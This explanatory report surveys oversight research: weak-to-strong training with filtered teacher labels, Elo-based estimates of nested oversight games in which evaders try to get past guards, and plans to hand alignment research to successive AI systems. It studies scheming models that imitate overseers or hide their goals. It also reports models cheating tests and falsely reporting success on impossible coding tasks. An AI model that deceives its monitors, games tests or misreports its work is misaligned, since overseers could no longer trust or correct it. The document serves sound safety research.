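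For chess, the filter's training puzzles and the puzzles it later scored both came from the website Lichess. Even after brief training on 10,000 solved puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles, but 95% of the moves the filter kept were right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then built a chain from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B, with each student becoming the next teacher. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

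| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered step from the 0.6B model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One filtered step from the 0.6B model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Official solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest model, chaining added 1.0 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. About half of the 4.1 points may come from a larger final teacher, because a single filtered step from an 8B model outside the chain reached 46.1%.

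A chain starting from such a poor player could beat training on the official solutions mainly because the filter also changes which puzzles the student sees. In the single-step experiment, Qwen3-14B reached 39.9% with official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles and 43.6% with official solutions to the puzzles the filter had selected. Using the teacher's moves on the selected puzzles raised this only slightly, to 44.1%. Another reason is that some of the teacher's supposed mistakes were good moves. The chess program Stockfish often rated them above the official solution.

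The filter tends to select easier puzzles, but this does not explain the result for the larger students. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on random puzzles of the same difficulty, with unfiltered labels, it reached only 35.9%. They suggest that the selected puzzles also give the student more consistent directions for learning.

The official solutions are therefore not a true ceiling in this comparison. Every student also had the same number of training puzzles, but that number leaves out the solved puzzles used to train the filters, so the filtered chain had more outside information than the table shows.

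### Why the errors can shrink

Even without filtering, Qwen3-14B learned to solve 38.1% of the puzzles, though only about 7% of the first teacher's moves were right. As in Möhn's experiments with iterated amplification, training may have acted like a vote, in which the right move wins because the teacher's mistakes are scattered among different wrong moves.

A student's existing knowledge helps too. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies open AI models, compares this knowledge to a prior in Bayesian statistics. The labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rules than for the correct ones, because the flawed rules also predict the mistakes. But if the student's prior favors the correct rules strongly enough, it may learn them anyway. In the team's experiments, Llama 3 8B outperformed its much smaller teacher on all 21 language datasets where there was room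 to improve.

Mathematical work on this effect often starts from the *misfit*, a measure of how much the trained student disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes the basic result as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that agrees with its teacher on everything has no misfit and gains nothing. Disagreement isn't enough either, because ε may be larger than the misfit. Such results also often assume that the student is capable of representing the correct rule exactly. Other theories assume that the student is unable to fit its teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) points out that neither approach usually guarantees that practical training will find the better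 solution.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence that mistakes are hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did. But students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, although finding that moment required the correct answers. They also tried rewarding students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

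A student's own knowledge can't replace outside information, however. EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The team notes that after many rounds, students might converge on whatever rule is most natural for them, even one unrelated to the task. The team also tried removing suspicious-looking labels, using a detection method that had itself learned from the weak teacher's labels. Removing them worked worse than training on all the data.

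Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filters on correct answers instead, which probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks and models differed too. In a filtered chain, people add new information at every link about which answers are right. A bad teacher then mainly produces fewer usable labels rather than worse ones, which raises β, the chance of recovery. Filtering can require a lot of data. If only 6.9% of a teacher's moves are right, collecting 50,000 moves that are 95% right takes almost 700,000 puzzles, even with an ideal filter.

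Lang and colleagues also use outside answers, but to identify questions for which the strong model doesn't need the weak label. They train the strong model on other tasks to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on a corrected version of the weak label. On the science questions, this raised PGR from 46% to 65%.

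### Shared mistakes and unfamiliar tasks

These corrections work best when the student and the teacher make different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, the student is unlikely to correct the teacher's wrong labels. This can happen when the training data contain a misleading pattern, such as a patient's age happening to correlate with a diagnosis. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. But the student may be very confident in predictions based on a misleading pattern, and a filter can't remove these errors if the people who supplied its reference answers share the blind spot.

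Rewarding a student for confidence in its own answers can also make it less accurate. In another of Lang and colleagues' experiments, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. Ordinary training on GPT-2's labels gave a PGR of 4%. With the confidence reward of Burns and colleagues, the PGR fell to −11%, which means the student did worse than GPT-2.

Correct labels are not always enough either. With OLMo2-1B as the chess teacher, 93% of the filtered labels were right, but the 13B student solved only 41.5% of the puzzles, compared with 54.5% after training on official solutions. Since the filter favours easy puzzles, the student may have seen too few of the hard ones that its teacher couldn't solve.

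A filter may also fail on a new kind of task. One test is to give a filter one right and one wrong answer and see whether it scores the right one higher. The filters trained on MMLU did so 92% of the time on the other multiple-choice tests, but a filter trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, hardly better than guessing. This matters for oversight because people most need help with tasks that have no answer key, and those may look quite different from the tasks that have one.

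For a familiar task, one can check how reliable a filter is. Suppose that it keeps n answers from a random sample of questions with known answers, and that a share r of these are wrong. For a cut-off score chosen in advance, the true share of wrong answers is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

In a test with 3,000 solved chess puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a cut-off that kept about 16% of the teacher's moves and for which this bound was below 10% at 90% confidence. However, they had tried 3,000 cut-offs, and after allowing for this, the best bound they could get was about 15%. In a chain, each link would also need its own guarantee, and four independent 90% guarantees would all hold only about 66% of the time.

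### When the student becomes worse than its teacher

In most of these experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the data are unfamiliar to the teacher. The teacher learned to recognise ordinary photographs, then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher.

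They also tested three realistic changes: wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue images from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. In these tests, students recovered an average of only 1.8% of the gap, compared with about 61% for ordinary photographs. Bootstrapping raised the average to 6.7%, but on the satellite images even the bootstrapped student was slightly worse than the first teacher. On the ordinary photographs, bootstrapping reduced the share of the gap recovered to 55%.

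Unfamiliar data did not always cause failure. A 7B Qwen student recovered 30% of the gap when judging product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers. But unfamiliar data is a particular concern for a chain of oversight, since each new overseer has to judge work that earlier ones have never seen.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. On the three sets of images, RAVEN raised the average PGR to 16% with three teachers, compared with 10% with equal weights. In most cases the student gave the most weight to the best teacher without seeing any correct answers. However, the teachers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and weighting can't correct a mistake that all the teachers make.

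A high PGR in one test may also not carry over to another model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the company's AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 with small Qwen models in 2026. The improvement vanished in a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that even an unlimited number of weak labels can fail to overcome the labels' flaws. They study whether two methods are *consistent*, meaning that their results approach the desired answers as the amount of data grows without limit. The first is ordinary training on weak labels. The second is *label refinement*, in which the strong model looks at weak labels and then writes new ones.

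The proof assumes that a model's answers are a mixture of several hidden "concepts", such as different personas. It also assumes that training meant to make the strong model behave as desired changes how often each concept appears, but not how the model answers within a concept, and that the questions stay the same. Finally, it assumes that the weak model's answers are biased and that the strong model lacks exact information about the bias.

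Under these assumptions, neither method is consistent. Ordinary training passes on the weak model's biases. In refinement, the strong model uses the weak labels only to infer the right concept, but it can infer the wrong one. For example, suppose the strong model should always answer as a careful expert, but does so for only 90% of its new labels. The other 10% come from the wrong persona, and generating more labels doesn't reduce that share.

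Somerstep and colleagues also describe a consistent method that estimates the concepts in the strong and weak models separately, matches them up, and combines the strong model's answers with the weak model's proportions. It works only if the data determine the concepts uniquely and each weak concept resembles its proper match more than any other. They tested a simplified version by teaching a persona to GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary training made the model's answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but taught the persona incompletely. The simplified version avoided both problems, but they say the method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

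The theorem does not rule out weak-to-strong training in general, since other theories describe conditions under which ordinary training succeeds. More labels cannot reduce an inconsistent method's error to zero, but the method may still be good enough if the remaining error is small. In a chain, this remaining error corresponds to d, the new error that each link adds in the model of error sizes.

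### When the student is not trying to do the task

The argument so far has assumed that once the labels show a student which task to do, it does that task as well as it can. Burns and colleagues warn that the student might instead learn to predict what its overseer would say. Both strategies give the same answer when the overseer is right, but only imitation matches the label when the overseer is wrong, so further training favours imitation.

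Present experiments may understate this danger. Large models have had little practice imitating small models' mistakes, but they have read enormous amounts of human writing and may become very good at predicting human mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training students for too long, but stopping early may not help if a model can already imitate people when training starts. The strong models in the experiments had probably also seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in human writing, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. In one encouraging test, though, an image model that had seen no labels beforehand still did much better than its weak teacher.

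A model could also have its own goal and give the expected answers only to pass training. Its knowledge would then help it work out which mistakes its overseer would miss. PGR would not reveal this, because the model could do excellent work on every task with known answers and behave differently elsewhere.

Filters have a similar weakness once such a student becomes the next teacher. A filter learns from answers that people can check, so if the teacher is always honest on those, the filter's training data contains no examples of deception. The teacher's internal state might still look different when it deceives, but the filter barely transferred from chess to exam questions, so there is little reason to count on it to detect that difference. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model seems to have learned the right task, people need to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary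 human supervision.

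## Nested oversight and the best number of steps

Weak-to-strong training relies on a strong model to do better than its teacher's labels. *Nested scalable oversight* assumes that the stronger system is trying to get past its overseer. A trusted weak AI system oversees an untrusted stronger one, and if the oversight succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues asked how likely such a chain is to succeed and how many steps it should have. They wanted numbers to compare with the safety standards of other industries, such as the US goal of keeping serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one case in 10,000 years of operation.

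### Scoring overseers and evaders

They treat each step as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an evader, which they call the Houdini. To measure skill, they use Elo scores, which come from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters. If the overseer's score is G and the evader's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

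For each game, up to 14 language models played both roles against one another. The researchers then looked for the scores that best reproduced the win rates. Each model has two scores per game, because a model that hides things well may not be good at noticing what others hide.

A third score, used as a proxy for general ability, comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

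Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some threshold g₁, a model cannot really play, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with slope m. Above a second threshold g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and skill is flat again:

- below g₁, skill = E₁
- between g₁ and g₂, skill = E₁ + m(g − g₁)
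- above g₂, skill = E₁ + m(g₂ − g₁)

If m is 0.5, for example, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points of skill.

They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and all three phases appeared in the results. The strongest models' programs played equally well because those models had found the winning strategy. The weaker models fitted the curve less well.

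### Four games

In Mafia, five villagers play against one Mafia member, whose identity they don't know. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote one player out. The villagers are the overseers, and they win by voting out the Mafia member. The Mafia member wins if only one villager is left. Skill in both roles rose with general ability, but the villagers' skill rose faster.

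In Debate, two models argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge counted as the overseer and the debaters as evaders. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. This makes sense because the debater defending the right answer improves along with its opponent. On one of the three other sets of questions, neither the judges' skill nor the debaters' skill changed much with general ability.

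The other two games are Backdoor Code, which concerns hidden flaws in code, and Wargames, which concerns escape scenarios. In Backdoor Code, the overseers started ahead but barely improved with general ability, while the evaders improved steeply, so the evaders would eventually overtake them. In Wargames, the overseers improved with general ability and the evaders mostly did not. Oversight would work best in a game where the overseers start ahead and also gain more from extra ability.

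### Dividing the gap

Suppose the most capable overseer we trust is 400 points of general ability below the system we want to oversee. It can oversee that system directly or through a chain of systems of intermediate ability, each overseeing the next. With n equal steps, each system is 400/n points above its overseer.

In the simplest case, both lines have a slope of 1. Suppose also that the first overseer is as good at overseeing as the final system is at evading, so the gap in skill is 0. An evader with the same general ability as the first overseer would then be 400 points behind it in skill. Overseers therefore have a strong advantage in this game, beating evaders of their own general ability 91% of the time.

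With a single step, the overseer and the final system are equally skilled, so the overseer wins half the time. With two steps, the overseer first faces a system halfway between it and the final system. This intermediate system's skill at evading is 200 points below the overseer's skill, so the overseer wins 76% of the time. The intermediate system then oversees the final system. Its skill at overseeing is 200 points above the final system's skill at evading, so it also wins 76% of the time. Both steps must succeed, which happens with probability 0.76², or about 58%.

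With n steps, each overseer has a lead of 400 − 400/n points, and the chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^(1/n − 1))⁻ⁿ.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success of each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two steps are best. Smaller steps are easier, but no step can succeed more than 91% of the time, because overseers lose 9% of games even against systems of their own ability. Beyond two steps, the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of making each step easier.

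For a general gap D and a skill gap S, with both slopes still equal to 1, the formula is

(1 + 10^((S − D + D/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

Engels and colleagues found no exact expression for the best number of steps, n, so they tried every number from 1 to 20 and analysed the extreme cases. If the game favours overseers so much that failures are rare, the chain's risk is roughly n times the risk of one step. For a gap of D points, the best n then approaches D × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6 steps, or nine in practice. If an overseer loses to an evader of its own ability once in a million games, overseeing a system 1,500 points above it would fail about 0.56% of the time in a single step but only 0.0023% in nine.

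If the game strongly favours evaders, a single step is best. This is already true when S = D, so that overseers and evaders of the same general ability are equally skilled. For a gap of 400, one step then succeeds 9.1% of the time, two steps 5.8% and three 3.2%. A little algebra explains why. If the odds of failing in a single step are x to 1, the odds of failing at each of two half-sized steps are √x to 1. The two-step chain succeeds with probability

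1/(1 + √x)² = 1/(1 + 2√x + x),

which is always less than the single step's 1/(1 + x). When the slopes differ, the numerical results suggest that one step is best whenever S is above the average of the two slopes times D.

If the skill gap stays the same, oversight gets easier as the general gap grows, because overseers are then further ahead of evaders as capable as themselves. With a skill gap of 0 and a general gap of 800, they are 800 points ahead instead of 400, and a chain of five steps succeeds 88% of the time. This doesn't mean that more capable systems are easier to oversee, because in any particular game where evader skill rises with general ability, a more capable target also means a larger skill gap.

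The calculations also assume that all steps are equal in size. If overseers gain more from general ability than evaders do, their lead grows along the chain, and a chain with short early steps and longer later ones could do better than one with equal steps.

### What the four estimates mean

For a general gap of 400 and the best number of steps in each case, applying the method to the fitted lines gives a 51.7% chance of success for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances are lower for larger gaps. According to a summary by Engels and colleagues, success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, although in the paper the figure for Debate levels off near 50%. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller or larger gaps.

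Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because its judge only has to choose between two answers, so a coin toss would succeed half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed gap, but a rate of 51.7% means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. Two coin tosses would both succeed only a quarter of the time, so the figure can stay near 50% only because the method is free to choose a single step. If the debaters' line is exactly flat, a chain can't help, because the first judge would already face debaters as hard to judge as the final ones, and further steps could only lower the product of the steps' success rates.

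Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games, but this does not seem to be true of Mafia. If each day's vote removed one of the surviving players at random, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that begin with a day and 46.7% of games that begin with a night, both far above the estimate of 13.5%. Perhaps a strong Mafia member misleads the villagers so well that they do worse than chance, but villagers who knew this could draw lots instead. The straight lines may also stop being accurate at such a large gap.

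No two models in the study were as much as 400 points apart. The weakest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had a general score of 1103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1377. In a 2026 ranking by Arena, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1506, 200 points more than Granite 4.1, a small open model from IBM, which scored 1306. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking in November 2026 with 1527, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which would put it 150 points above the best model in the study. However, scores from different years are only roughly comparable because Arena has changed how it collects votes and corrects for biases (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

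These scores are also an imperfect measure of general ability because, as IT之家 notes, they reflect what users prefer. In *Import AI 411*, Clark (2025) describes an analysis of two million of the site's comparisons. It found that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. If such practices inflate some models' scores, they also distort the slopes of the lines.

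None of the estimates is anywhere near the standards for reactors. In the example with equal slopes, overseers would have to be about 1,900 points ahead of evaders of the same ability, losing to them only about once in 63,000 games, to reduce the chance of failure to one in 10,000 for a gap of 400.

### If a failed step can be repaired

Multiplying the success rates assumes, as Lewis's product did, that a chain never recovers from a failed step. The assumption is reasonable if a deceptive system gets past its overseer and becomes the next overseer. It could then approve another deceptive system and hide the evidence from people. Engels and colleagues have this kind of permanent failure in mind when they define a *control half-life*, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to a half. If a new chain of oversight takes place at regular intervals and each has a probability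 p of failing, the half-life is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

intervals. With p = 1%, this is 69 intervals. With the failure rate of 48.3% estimated for Debate, it is about one.

The assumption is too pessimistic if the failure is an unintentional weakness that matters less at the next step, or if people check each new system using their own evidence. To show how much this matters, we add a recovery rate β to the earlier example. The table gives the probability that the last system is sound if β is the same at every step.

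| Steps | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 52.1% | 73.0% |

With β = 0.1, three steps are very slightly better than two. With β = 0.3, every additional step helps, and the probability approaches 77%. The best number of steps therefore depends heavily on recovery, which Engels and colleagues neither modeled nor measured.

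Their model also treats every new system as trying to deceive its overseer. If only one in ten does so and the others become sound overseers anyway, one step succeeds 95.0% of the time in the same example without recovery, two steps 95.3% and three 94.8%. The number of steps then hardly matters, and making deceptive systems rarer would help far more.

The model may be too optimistic about what happens after an overseer wins. In the model, the chain then continues with the stronger system as a trusted overseer, but catching a system in a deception does not make it trustworthy. Developers would have to retrain it, and the retraining might only change how it deceives. If an overseer catches 76% of deceptive systems and developers keep retraining until one passes, there is a 75% chance that a deceptive system gets through within five attempts.

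Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may not be independent, which could make errors either grow or shrink along the chain. Suppose that each step in the two-step chain still succeeds 76% of the time on its own. The chain then succeeds between 52% of the time, if the two steps never fail together, and 76% of the time, if they always do. Two steps therefore beat one in this example however their failures are related. The four-step chain could succeed anywhere between 40% and 85% of the time, so it could be much better or much worse than the two-step chain.

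Overseers that rely on earlier overseers' reports are likely to repeat their mistakes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that in a stack of judges where each sees only the previous one's output, no judge can recover a distinction that an earlier one has lost. Nested oversight can avoid this problem if each overseer examines the next system directly or receives additional evidence, such as a record of the sources a system consulted.

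### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models or run a full chain of these games. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for whole chains. The evaders in their games were ordinary models instructed to deceive. A model that had learned deception in training might behave differently, but many of the models in the study were proprietary, so the researchers could not train them to deceive.

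Newer experiments cast doubt on the straight lines. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) tested ten language models in a smaller version of Mafia, with separate scores for deceiving others, detecting deception and revealing what one knows. Smaller models repeatedly did better than their companies' flagship models, so general ability may be a poor guide to these skills.

The evidence on debate is also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy, with only one debater, brought no improvement.

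Debate did not help AI judges as consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. If general ability were all that mattered, two judges with the same initial accuracy should not respond so differently. The results suggest that in a chain that starts with a person, debate may help more at the first link than at later ones, where AI systems are the judges.

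Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems. A critic from the stronger model helped the weaker judge in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The condition they found is more specific: the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. They note that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But the result suggests that greater ability in the model being overseen can sometimes make oversight easier, which is impossible in a theoretical model where the evader's skill can only rise or stay flat as its ability grows.

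In the pairs where the critic helped, most of the benefit came from its first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An overseer at each link might therefore need only one independent critique instead of a full debate, at least on tasks like these, where a program can check the answer.

Engels and colleagues wanted others to apply their method to more realistic situations, such as training on human preferences. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a related method for such training, in which a lie detector selects answers for expensive human reviewers to examine. They report favourable trends in undetected deception with larger models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) applies the idea of a capability gap to negotiations between unequal models, using the models' written reasoning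 to look for deception. Both papers study a single step of oversight.

Clark thinks an overseer might keep up with a much more capable system if it can take, say, a hundred actions for every one the system takes. The Elo model leaves out this possibility. Clark's suggestion is plausible, since human overseers often lack time to check. But the study did not vary the relative speed of the two sides, so it doesn't show how many points of ability an overseer would gain from facing a slower opponent.

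## Handing alignment research to successive AI systems

In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, an overseer has to beat only one opponent. A more ambitious plan gives AI systems the job of making their own successors safe. People and a first system, Agent 0, study the next one, Agent 1, and estimate how likely it is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, Agent 1 joins the research on Agent 2, and so on. People do a smaller share of the work in each generation.

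The main attraction of handing alignment research to AI systems is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI systems will greatly accelerate the research that makes AI more capable. If human experts, who are slow and scarce, still had to do all the safety research, they would probably run out of time.

### The argument from induction

Leike and colleagues suggested an argument by induction for recursive reward modeling. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default with Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, Garriga-Alonso makes a similar argument for handing alignment research to successive AI systems. He argues that models such as Claude Opus 3 are already genuinely good and that each generation can help align the next. The argument doesn't need the universal safety checker that Rice's theorem rules out, because each generation only has to judge one particular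 successor.

The second part of the argument has several points in its favor. A new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can observe the new model's values forming before being overtaken. Developers can also examine the new model's written reasoning and internal states. As long as no single model gets far enough ahead to do irreparable damage, they can learn from a generation that turns out badly.

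Carlsmith adds that the plan can start with a fairly modest goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. If people could build a safe superintelligence without help, they could also build this system. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't build a safe superintelligence.

Garriga-Alonso's opponent in the debate replies that we may get only one chance. This worry makes most sense for a model that schemes while doing safety research, because it could pass its own goals to its successor and leave any visible harm to later models. The probability of recovery, β, would then be close to zero.

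Whether the steps stay small is also disputed. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, so by that measure the gap between successive generations is widening. On scales like Elo, progress looks closer to linear. The induction depends on how much harder it gets to check a successor's work, which neither scale measures.

An induction also carries forward only the property it is about. Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent 1 is going to do research on Agent 2, people must be able to assess that research well enough to reach a reliable verdict on Agent 2, even if they have shown that Agent 1 is not scheming.

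### Which research can people check?

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. For example, one can assess the accuracy of a string theory textbook by reading it, or by looking at its authors' reputations and the peer review. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about AI systems, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

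How well people can evaluate alignment research depends on the kind of research. Research that aims to improve a number, such as a score on a test of honesty, is the easiest to evaluate. Experimental science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it because experiments expose many mistakes. Carlsmith is most concerned about *conceptual* research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Some alignment research is conceptual, including much of the work of combining scattered results into an overall judgment about safety.

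Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, AI researchers could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI system to reproduce recent results that were missing from its training data. Such experiments might also show that the available methods are of limited use. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI debates about it.

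Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about the experimental part, because it also requires many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and what the result means for a more capable system.

### Honest research with a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that honest alignment research by AI systems could look convincing and still be wrong. They set aside sabotage by the systems doing the research, as well as the case where nobody finds a way to make the next system safe, since people would then at least know that they had failed.

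The argument begins with the problem that developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people may systematically misjudge the results. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and physicists eventually gave up the idea because of experimental evidence. In AI safety, developers might discover a mistake only from the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

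Training on human approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a research agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers miss 20 of them. Reviewers see a tenfold improvement, from 80 errors to 8, but the total has fallen less than fourfold, from 100 to 28. The share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 71%.

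AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested would know what the test is for. A large volume of research leaves reviewers less time for each result, and some arguments may eventually be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

Many errors by current AI systems are still easy to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Evaluators could measure these rates only because they knew the tasks were impossible.

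### Three checkers with a shared blind spot

An obvious defence is to have several AI systems check every result. If each checker misses 10% of flaws and the misses are independent, three checkers will all miss a given flaw only 0.1% of the time. Majority voting in iterated amplification also requires this independence.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are shared. Then 5% of all flaws are invisible to every checker. Each checker also misses another 5% of flaws on its own, which is 5/95, or about 5.3%, of the flaws outside the blind spot. With n checkers, the share of flaws that get past all of them is

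0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)ⁿ.

| Checkers | Flaws missed by all, independent misses | Flaws missed by all, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second checker is useful, but the third adds little, and the next seven add almost nothing. Making the checkers more careful helps only if it shrinks the blind spot they share. If each of the three checkers halved the misses it makes on its own, about 5% of flaws would still get through.

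Shared assumptions cause a similar problem when someone combines results that are each correct as far as they go. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, but rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. To put numbers on this, start from even odds, and let each result be twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent results make the odds 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the risk remains 50%. The total risk is then

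0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

or about fifty times the first estimate. Another ten papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

In a chain of ten generations that cannot recover from a failure, someone who treated all the papers as independent would estimate the total risk at about 1%. If each generation's assessment relied on a different theory with the same one in ten chance of being wrong, the risk would be about 41%. If all ten relied on the same theory, it would be about 11%, because the failures would mostly happen together. Shared assumptions lead to overconfidence in each assessment, but using the same assumptions across generations can reduce how often the chain fails.

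Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods can solve this problem. Debate and recursive reward modeling split a question into parts, but an overall safety assessment must combine many uncertain judgments whose errors are related in unknown ways. Asking an AI system to choose a few important papers would make this easier, but the assessment would then depend on which papers it chose.

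### What AI researchers have done so far

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that test parts of the plan. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had already spent seven days on four existing methods. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem with a shared forum and only vague starting directions. Anthropic reports that the agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' gains vanished in a production model, so they may have found something specific to the small models they worked with.

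The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on a small model. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, averaged so that it had to improve results on every test. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test was hidden from them completely.

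The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test in all ten cases. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method also beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best AI method was the highest-scoring of about 150.

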